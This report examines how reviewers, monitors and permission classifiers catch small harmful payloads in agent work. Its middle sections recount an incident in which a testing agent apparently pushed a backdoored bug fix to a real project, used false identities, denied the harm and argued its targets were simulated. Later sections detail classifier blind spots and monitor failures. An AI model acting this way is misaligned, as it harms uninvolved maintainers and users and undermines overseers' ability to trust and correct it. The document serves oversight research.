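# Catching small malicious payloads hidden inside long, otherwise helpful agent outputs

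## Why a small harmful part of a long piece of work is hard to catch

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. People now give agents jobs that take hours, and they check the result much as they would check a colleague's work. This works poorly when nearly all of the result is useful but a very small part is harmful.

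Suppose a company asks an agent to write a document importer so that customers can upload archives of files to its website. The agent delivers 3,000 lines of code in 40 files. The importer handles ordinary archives correctly, so customers who upload them won't notice that one line lets a specially prepared archive write files outside the upload folder. Someone who knows about that line can use it to take over the server.

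That line is the payload, the small part of an output that does the harm. In other kinds of work the payload might be a command, a link or one altered figure.

The developer who has to find the harmful part can look in two places, the transcript and the diff. The transcript is the record of the agent's messages, actions and results in one session. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent can end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The diff lists exactly what changed between two versions of a text or program. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the diff is part of a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. GitHub's documentation, *Pull requests*, describes one tab for the diff and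 a separate one for the automated tests.

If somebody put the importer's line there on purpose, it is a backdoor, meaning code that gives hidden access or powers to someone who knows a secret trigger. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors* (2018), divide a backdoor into an input source (here the upload form), a trigger (the prepared archive), a payload, and a privileged state (the access the attacker ends up with). They use "payload" more narrowly than most, for the step that leads from the trigger to the privileged state.

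### What passing the tests leaves open

The developer will probably run the tests first. Anthropic notes in its guide that coding agents are usually graded the same way, by whether the code runs and the tests pass. The importer passes because tests of an importer upload ordinary archives.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Last Secure Code Benchmark* uses the faulty importer as an illustration, measured how often insecure code passes this kind of test. They turned each of 150 vulnerabilities from real software into three tasks: fill in a missing function, write a whole missing file, or rebuild a larger part of the program. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. The researchers ran two hidden sets of tests on each result. One checked that the code worked, and the other replayed a known attack against the running program. Six leading agents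 produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the best produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%. For each of the six, at least 48% of tasks ended in code that worked but failed the security tests.

The benchmark's design explains much of this. The researchers accepted a set of functional tests only if both the vulnerable and the repaired versions of the program passed it, so those tests could not distinguish the two. The 25.1% figure is not an estimate for everyday code, because the researchers favoured difficult cases, with repairs spread over many lines and files.

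*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller gap between working and secure code. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code worked on 48 tasks, with five sessions each, and was told to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified. It scored 94.2% for working code and 87.1% for secure code. Six tasks came out insecure in all five sessions, so running the agent again would not have helped with those. A general request for security raised the secure share to 91.2% but lowered the working share to 88.8%.

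The size of the gap depends on the tasks. Neither experiment involved a flaw planted in the agents' work. Wu and colleagues could test for security only because they already had the attack, and the developer with a brand-new importer has no such attack to test with.

### Reading, judging actions and comparing

Reading the work means checking the diff or transcript afterwards for anything wrong. The reader can be a person or a monitor, which is an AI model or program that checks an agent's actions or outputs for harm. This requires only the work and a willing reader, but often there is no reader. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted reviews on 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI tools and 10% only by people.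 Overall, a person took part in reviewing about 16% of the pull requests.

The same data suggest that people don't neglect agents' work more than other people's. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing roughly 30% of each kind. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's. Duma and colleagues also count bare approvals such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, so even the 16% overstates how much reading people did.

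Even reviewers who do read the code can wrongly believe they understand it, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026). A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change fails. A reviewer can accept an agent's change that has already passed its automated tests without understanding it, and nothing will reveal the mistake. Code from a language model also tends to look plausible when it is faulty. Spinellis draws on general psychology, including a study of how well students could explain can openers and photocopiers, so his argument gives a reason to expect poor reading but doesn't measure it.

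Another kind of check has a person or a program allow or block each command before the agent runs it. For a long time, Claude Code asked its user for permission each time by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after many routine ones, is probably part of the reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, an AI classifier that decides in the user's place. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

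This works well for harmful acts, such as deleting a database or sending a password to an outside address, but poorly for the importer. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier does not check edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that people can review them later through version control (the system that stores every past version of the code). Whoever reads the diff therefore still has to catch the harmful line.

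Comparing the work with a reference avoids much of this difficulty. The reference can be an independent copy, an earlier version, a stored value or a permitted list. Someone who looks up the flight reservation in the database needs no theory about what the agent might have done wrong, because a mismatch is enough to reveal a problem. Thomas and Francillon point out that version-control records can show exactly when a backdoor entered a program and who added it, and they cite a failed attempt to put one into the Linux kernel in 2003. Where only the compiled program is available, comparing successive releases can at least show which one introduced the backdoor.

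Comparison works only if somebody already has the right answer, or most of it, and nobody has that for the importer. Its diff compares it with the previous version, but correctly marks all 3,000 lines as new. If the agent had been fixing a typo, a single unexpected line would stand out at once.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Describing how well a reviewer performs takes at least two numbers. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer flags; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags. These are the usual definitions, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate intrusion detectors for industrial systems, gives the same formulas under other names. But Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected papers that use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms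 that are false, and others that use it for the share of attacks missed. A quoted rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

Two more quantities decide what a flag is worth. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for the prevalence,

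$$\text{precision} = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are harmful and flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share of all items that are harmless but flagged. The formula is Bayes' theorem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to computer security and called precision the "Bayesian detection rate".

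This example uses invented round numbers. Of 10,000 code changes, 10 are harmful, so *p* is 0.1%. A reviewer with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 9 of the 10, but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless changes. Only about 8% of the roughly 109 flags are on harmful changes. The table varies one rate at a time. Its last column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful items flagged and the share of harmless items passed. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

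| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful changes caught | False alarms | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 of 10 | about 100 | 8% | 94.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 of 10 | about 100 | 9% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 of 10 | about 10 | 47% | 95.0% |

Catching every harmful change would barely raise precision. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises it from 8% to 47%, though balanced accuracy barely changes. One harmful change in ten still goes undetected, and a single backdoor may be enough for an attacker.

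In his own, harsher example, Axelsson assumed a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of intrusions. Even a detector that flags all 20 would need a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He believed that if too many alarms were false, the security officer would soon learn to ignore them all, including the real ones.

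Accuracy, the share of all items that the reviewer gets right, is misleading here. In the invented example, a reviewer who never flags anything scores 99.9%, higher than the 99.0% scored by the one who catches 9 of the 10 harmful changes. Erbacher rejects the measure because correctly passed harmless items dominate the score but have no value to the defender.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common harmful changes are in the test set. If half the changes were harmful, 99% of the first reviewer's flags in the table would be correct, even though the reviewer would be no more skilled. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision together with the detection rate, and warns that both can mislead when harm is far more common in the test set than in the real world. It often is in experiments, since researchers can hardly ask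 a volunteer to read a thousand harmless changes for each harmful one.

The two-stage classifier in Claude Code provides a real example. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks only the actions the first stage flagged, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The miss rates are based on only 52 real cases. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (another invented figure), about one in ninety blocked actions would be dangerous with the first stage alone, compared with about one in six with both stages.

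Long sessions make detection harder because false alarms add up. If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one. Anthropic addressed this by letting the agent continue after a block and look for a safer route, so a false alarm leads to a retry instead of ending the session.

### Who put the line there

The same harmful line could have got into the importer in several ways. The agent may have written it on purpose. It may have followed instructions planted in a web page it read, an attack known as prompt injection. Or it may have left out a check by mistake, as the agents that Wu and colleagues tested may well have done.

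An agent can also do deliberate harm without having aims of its own. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project in July 2026 while working on a test its operators had set.

Thomas and Francillon think intent is sometimes visible. For example, a secret password written into a program to let its owner skip the normal login is clearly deliberate. But they also define a "deniable backdoor", which looks like a bug, and conclude that nobody can distinguish it from an accident on technical grounds alone. The remaining evidence is circumstantial, such as whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. They concede that judging this evidence relies on human intuition and can't prove intent.

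The cause of a harmful line matters little when deciding whether to block it. Anthropic's classifier blocks a dangerous action whether it comes from an overeager agent, an honest mistake, an injected instruction or a misaligned model. But the cause affects what the developer does next. A mistake needs a repair, an injected instruction means finding the page it came from, and a deliberately planted line is a reason to distrust the other 2,999. Honest mistakes are also common enough that a planted flaw can pass for one. A developer who finds the fault in the importer and files it as an ordinary bug will usually be right, but would file a deliberate one the same way.

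## An AI agent's malicious code inside a working bug fix, July 2026

On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that an agent it was running had offered a real open-source project a working bug fix bundled with code that would have compromised the computers of the project's users. People outside AISI spotted the harmful code, and the project never accepted it. A developer who finds a harmful line usually has to guess whether it was intentional, but this case involved much less guesswork because AISI had the agent's transcript.

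### A cyber exercise with open internet access

AISI measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to break in and retrieve protected data. In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Both choices were common practice in this kind of testing.

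In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and onto the live internet. Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from 9 of that model's 43 runs.

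These figures can't support a misbehaviour rate for each model. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single chain of behaviour.

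AISI also made a mistake that probably contributed. In some runs, its instructions put a network off limits that the agent had to cross to solve the exercise. In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with these instructions, the agent tried to attack the forbidden route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt AISI had published and concluded that the models seemed to have found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. His conclusion fits the pull request, since AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, but it doesn't fit those seven runs. AISI adds that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

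### The pull request

In the most serious run, the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then searched the internet for words connected with the theme of the exercise and found a GitHub repository (a project's store of code) whose name matched one of them. According to The Hacker News's reconstruction from AISI's technical report, the agent planned to get harmful code into the project, wait for an automatic update to carry it to a machine inside the range, and then take over that machine. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it gets from someone else. But the range did not get software from this repository, and neither the repository nor its maintainer had any connection to AISI or the exercise.

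The pull request was titled "Fix crash by adding fallback", and the fix was genuine. If the maintainer had merged the pull request, the harmful code would have compromised anyone developing the project and, through the release process, anyone who later downloaded the installers. Testing the fix would not have revealed the harmful code, just as uploading an ordinary archive does not reveal the fault in the importer, because in both cases the useful part works as it should.

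A bug fix is probably easier to check than an importer because its purpose is narrow. A reader knows roughly what the diff should contain, so code that does something else looks out of place. The agent persisted when people objected. Over about 34 hours, it pressed for approval under false identities, denied that the code was harmful and replaced it with new versions.

### Who noticed what

The first warning came from an outside developer, who read the diff and wrote publicly that the pull request contained malware and that the project should not merge it. The Hacker News credits this developer with stopping the attack.

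AISI also describes a member of the public who suspected that some code was malicious and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. This may have been the same person, but the code seems to have come from elsewhere. According to Simon Willison (2026), the technical report's timeline lists the test under a separate bug report that the agent had filed with harmful instructions in it. The agent briefly had access to the tester's isolated environment.

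Someone who only reads the diff has to work out from the text what the code would do. Running the code shows what it does, at least under the conditions of the test, even if no one has spotted the harmful line. But the precaution mattered here, because on an ordinary computer the test would have given the agent access to the tester's own files.

The maintainer closed the pull request. According to AISI's public summary, a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused it, while The Hacker News reports that the bystander's warning came before the refusal. Both accounts can be true, but the order affects how much we can learn about code review from the case. A maintainer who has just read a warning has reason to think this diff is far more likely than average to be harmful, and so to read it closely. People who read the later versions were also forewarned, because they knew what had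 been in the first. The case therefore doesn't show whether the maintainer would have noticed the malicious code unaided.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's own security monitoring, which didn't examine code, flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. They ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

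Unlike reading the code, traffic monitoring is unaffected by a convincing bug fix. However, it doesn't show what the traffic is for, and here it depended on the agent happening to use an unusual route. It also caught the unsanctioned behaviour late, as that had begun on 25 July. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent behind the pull request carried on until it reached its token limit, a cap on how much text it could process. If so, AISI's intervention did not end that run.

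After the alert, AISI's staff could read the agent's plan in the transcript, which the people on GitHub didn't have when the bystander was judging a stranger's code. AISI's staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading, to find out whether anything similar had happened elsewhere.

### How narrow the margin was

AISI concludes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It also acknowledges that its own monitoring was general and worked after the fact. Monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

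Most of the agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues studied had no recorded review, which supports AISI's view of the margin. Someone happened to read this pull request and was willing to make a public accusation, but a project can't count on that.

The agent was also a stranger to the project, which alone is a reason for caution. Maintainers have less reason to be wary of their own agent or of a trusted colleague, such as the co-maintainer who put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a widely used compression library. So the case is weak evidence about the developer who asked for the 3,000-line importer and wants it to work.

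This single catch doesn't show how often reviewers detect harmful changes. Measuring that requires knowing how many they miss, so researchers run experiments in which they plant flaws themselves and see whether developers find them. The incident also doesn't show how often agents plant harmful code in ordinary use. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, in configurations that customers can't buy, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

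AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs the tests. It was then able to resume most of them.

### Replaying the incident

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It was unclear whether it attacked because it had mistaken real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) replayed the run to test this in a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

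Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their earlier work with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary from the point just before the agent submitted the malicious change, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the agent continue, with another program simulating the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

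After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An agent's answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a task.

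A monitor that searches an agent's transcripts for explicit reasoning about real-world harm can also miss many attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found any such reasoning in 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked, depending on the model.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, but a human who uses such tools would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing the task, though they say their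 evidence for the cause is indirect.

Reading an agent's transcript doesn't always help a monitor, because the agent's reasoning can mislead it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour in that case, because the agent's reasoning seemed to justify it. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code to avoid a similar problem. AISI's staff knew that the maintainer was real, so the agent's arguments could not mislead them, but a monitor without that knowledge might accept them.

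### How other models behaved

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the agent had a cyber challenge with a specified target and a summary of its earlier failed attempts. The researchers measured how often it tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the challenge:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
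| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The behaviour is clearly not limited to one model or company. AISI had already reported the result for OpenAI's newer model in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). But these rates come from difficult cyber challenges with the classifiers off, and they too are weak evidence about an agent asked to fix a bug. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is especially hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

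The low scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, as did Opus 4.8 and, in the runs where it held back, Mythos 5. These models might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier. Anthropic's newer models mainly cited harm or the limits of the task, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues can't confirm this, because those models were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their alignment (whether they reliably act as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

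AISI planned from the start to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, review the case. By late October it was sharing the transcripts with METR, but no review appears to have been published by the end of November 2026.

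## 1,053 testers and one dangerous command among routine approvals

The bystander who spotted the harmful code in July was reading a stranger's pull request. People who use a coding agent are usually reviewing requests from an agent that works for them. It asks their permission dozens of times in a session, and almost every request is harmless. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people in this position refused a dangerous command about one time in seven.

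### The swapped prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment made for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions on these commands with those of auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier decides in the user's place.

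The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, the testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the other 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
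| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, we would expect them to catch about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. They caught 6, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

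### How much of this is fatigue?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue and laboratory studies of people watching for rare targets both predict this decline.

Fatigue that builds up during a session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have brought the habit of approving from their own work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared what happened to a throwaway environment. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

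Length may not fully explain the decline either. Anthropic does not say whether it timed the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, which is evidence against another explanation, that the later commands were harder to recognise.

The 5% figure also comes from a fairly small group. Anthropic gives no group sizes, but the overall refusal rate was 13.6%. If the rate never exceeded 17% at any stage, at most about 300 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, so the 5% figure represents at most about 15 refusals.

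### Commands and plans

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The experiment shows what happens when a dangerous command does turn up.

The 3% of prompts that users refuse is still a useful baseline, because someone who refused 3% at random, without reading any, would stop 3% of the dangerous ones. The testers' 5% late in a session isn't much higher, although the two figures come from different groups.

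Claude Code can also present a plan and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't click yes on everything. Most rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user can turn down a harmless plan because they wanted something else. But it's hard to do that without reading at least some of the plan.

Several differences could explain the gap. A plan is in ordinary language and is about what the user wants, while a permission prompt usually shows a command in the middle of the work, and refusing it delays everything. My best guess is that people read what they can easily judge, but usage data alone can't establish this.

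An experiment on prompt wording gives the idea some support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests were unsafe, and many of those looked harmless but had a problem in an earlier step. For example, the agent asked to send a report to an approved auditor, but had built the report from raw data that the user wanted to keep private.

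The researchers gave each group of 20 volunteers a different kind of prompt. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. Arranging the same facts around a plain statement of the consequence lowered it further to 24.2%.

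Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people more information. The last gain, from the log to the stated consequence, could be due to chance. The median decision also took longer, at 33.2 seconds with the stated consequence compared with 16.3 seconds with the short description, and approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Someone who answers a hundred prompts a day may not be willing to spend twice as long on each.

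Uninformative prompts also feature in real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

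Anthropic's data on settings suggest that this is common. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts users still saw.

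Some of these users still supervise their agents by interrupting them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, which found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that has visibly gone off course, but it is less likely to help with a single bad command in a session that otherwise looks fine.

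### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions before the classifier judges any of them. Actions that only read or search files go ahead at once, as do edits to files inside the project and actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands. All other actions reach the classifier, including running shell commands, making web requests, changing files outside the project and launching more agents.

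The classifier then receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and requests it issues), but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier actions, because an attacker could plant instructions in web pages or files the agent has read.

The classifier did worse on real cases of agents overstepping when Anthropic also gave it the agent's text and the results. When Anthropic withheld those and the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

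A drawback of the chosen design is that the classifier never receives the results of the agent's searches. If a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or bypassing review. The classifier checks the action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

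The classifier decides in two stages. In the fast stage, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass. If the fast stage flags an action, the classifier considers the same input again and reasons before it answers. A blocked agent can try another route, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user sees permission prompts again.

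Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test set | Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed. The 17% miss rate on real cases is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

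In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which did not authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history. The mistake is understandable, since people's requests are often vague, and Anthropic reports finding no change to the instructions that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

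The 11% miss rate in the August experiment falls between the two March figures, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic had changed the classifier in the meantime. Some of those changes followed a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

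### Problems with the comparison

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode in the August experiment. This is a serious omission, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March makes it very unlikely that auto mode was that extreme, but it comes from an earlier version tested on Anthropic employees' work. The testers' rate was probably low if they behaved at all like ordinary users.

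Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous but doesn't list them or explain how it chose them. If they closely matched the kinds of action in the classifier's instructions, auto mode had an advantage over testers who didn't have those instructions. Clearly dangerous commands may also leave little doubt about whether the user agreed to them, and that doubt caused most of the misses Anthropic examined in March.

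It's also unclear how well the testers represent ordinary users. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces, calls them paid developers. They had no project of their own to protect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners watched an agent more closely when the task felt riskier, which suggests the testers would have been more careful with their own work. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

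Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using the results to justify a change to it. The outside vendor recorded the approvals, which makes the results more credible, but Anthropic commissioned the study and decided what to publish. I trust the broad finding that most testers approved the command more than the precise ratio between 13.6% and 89%. Differences in stakes or in the choice of commands could easily move both numbers, but only very large differences would close the gap.

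Anthropic's figures from real use have different weaknesses. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and had a model grade them for harm. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

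These users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage falls without anyone being safer.

Anthropic also hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without the checks, so the test provides very little evidence about the classifier.

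Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In March it wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

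### Other experiments with people

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment, but several teams have run related ones. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people do tasks such as choosing a job candidate or replying to emails, with help from an agent the researchers had compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked a neutral question about whether participants had noticed anything unusual. Participants reported something in 8.6% of responses when they had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, and in 25.0% when an alert had interrupted their work at the suspicious moment.

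Technical professionals did no better than other participants. Their rate with the disclaimer was 6.8%, compared with 9.6% for everyone else, but the groups were too small to show that expertise made things worse. The study measured what people said they noticed, and someone might find an output odd and still accept it.

People did much better when judging requests was their whole task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

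| Experiment | Share of requests that were harmful or out of scope | Share of those refused | Share of other requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 50% | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 94.1% |

These experiments used different people and different kinds of harm, so the table can't isolate a cause. But participants who saw a bad request every second or third time had good reason to keep looking for more. The low figures came from the participants in Li and colleagues' study and Anthropic's testers, who were trying to get a job done and had no particular reason to expect trouble. Their situation was much closer to how people normally use an agent.

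Yan's results also cast doubt on showing people fewer prompts as a remedy. Another group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time. This group received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet it approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually.

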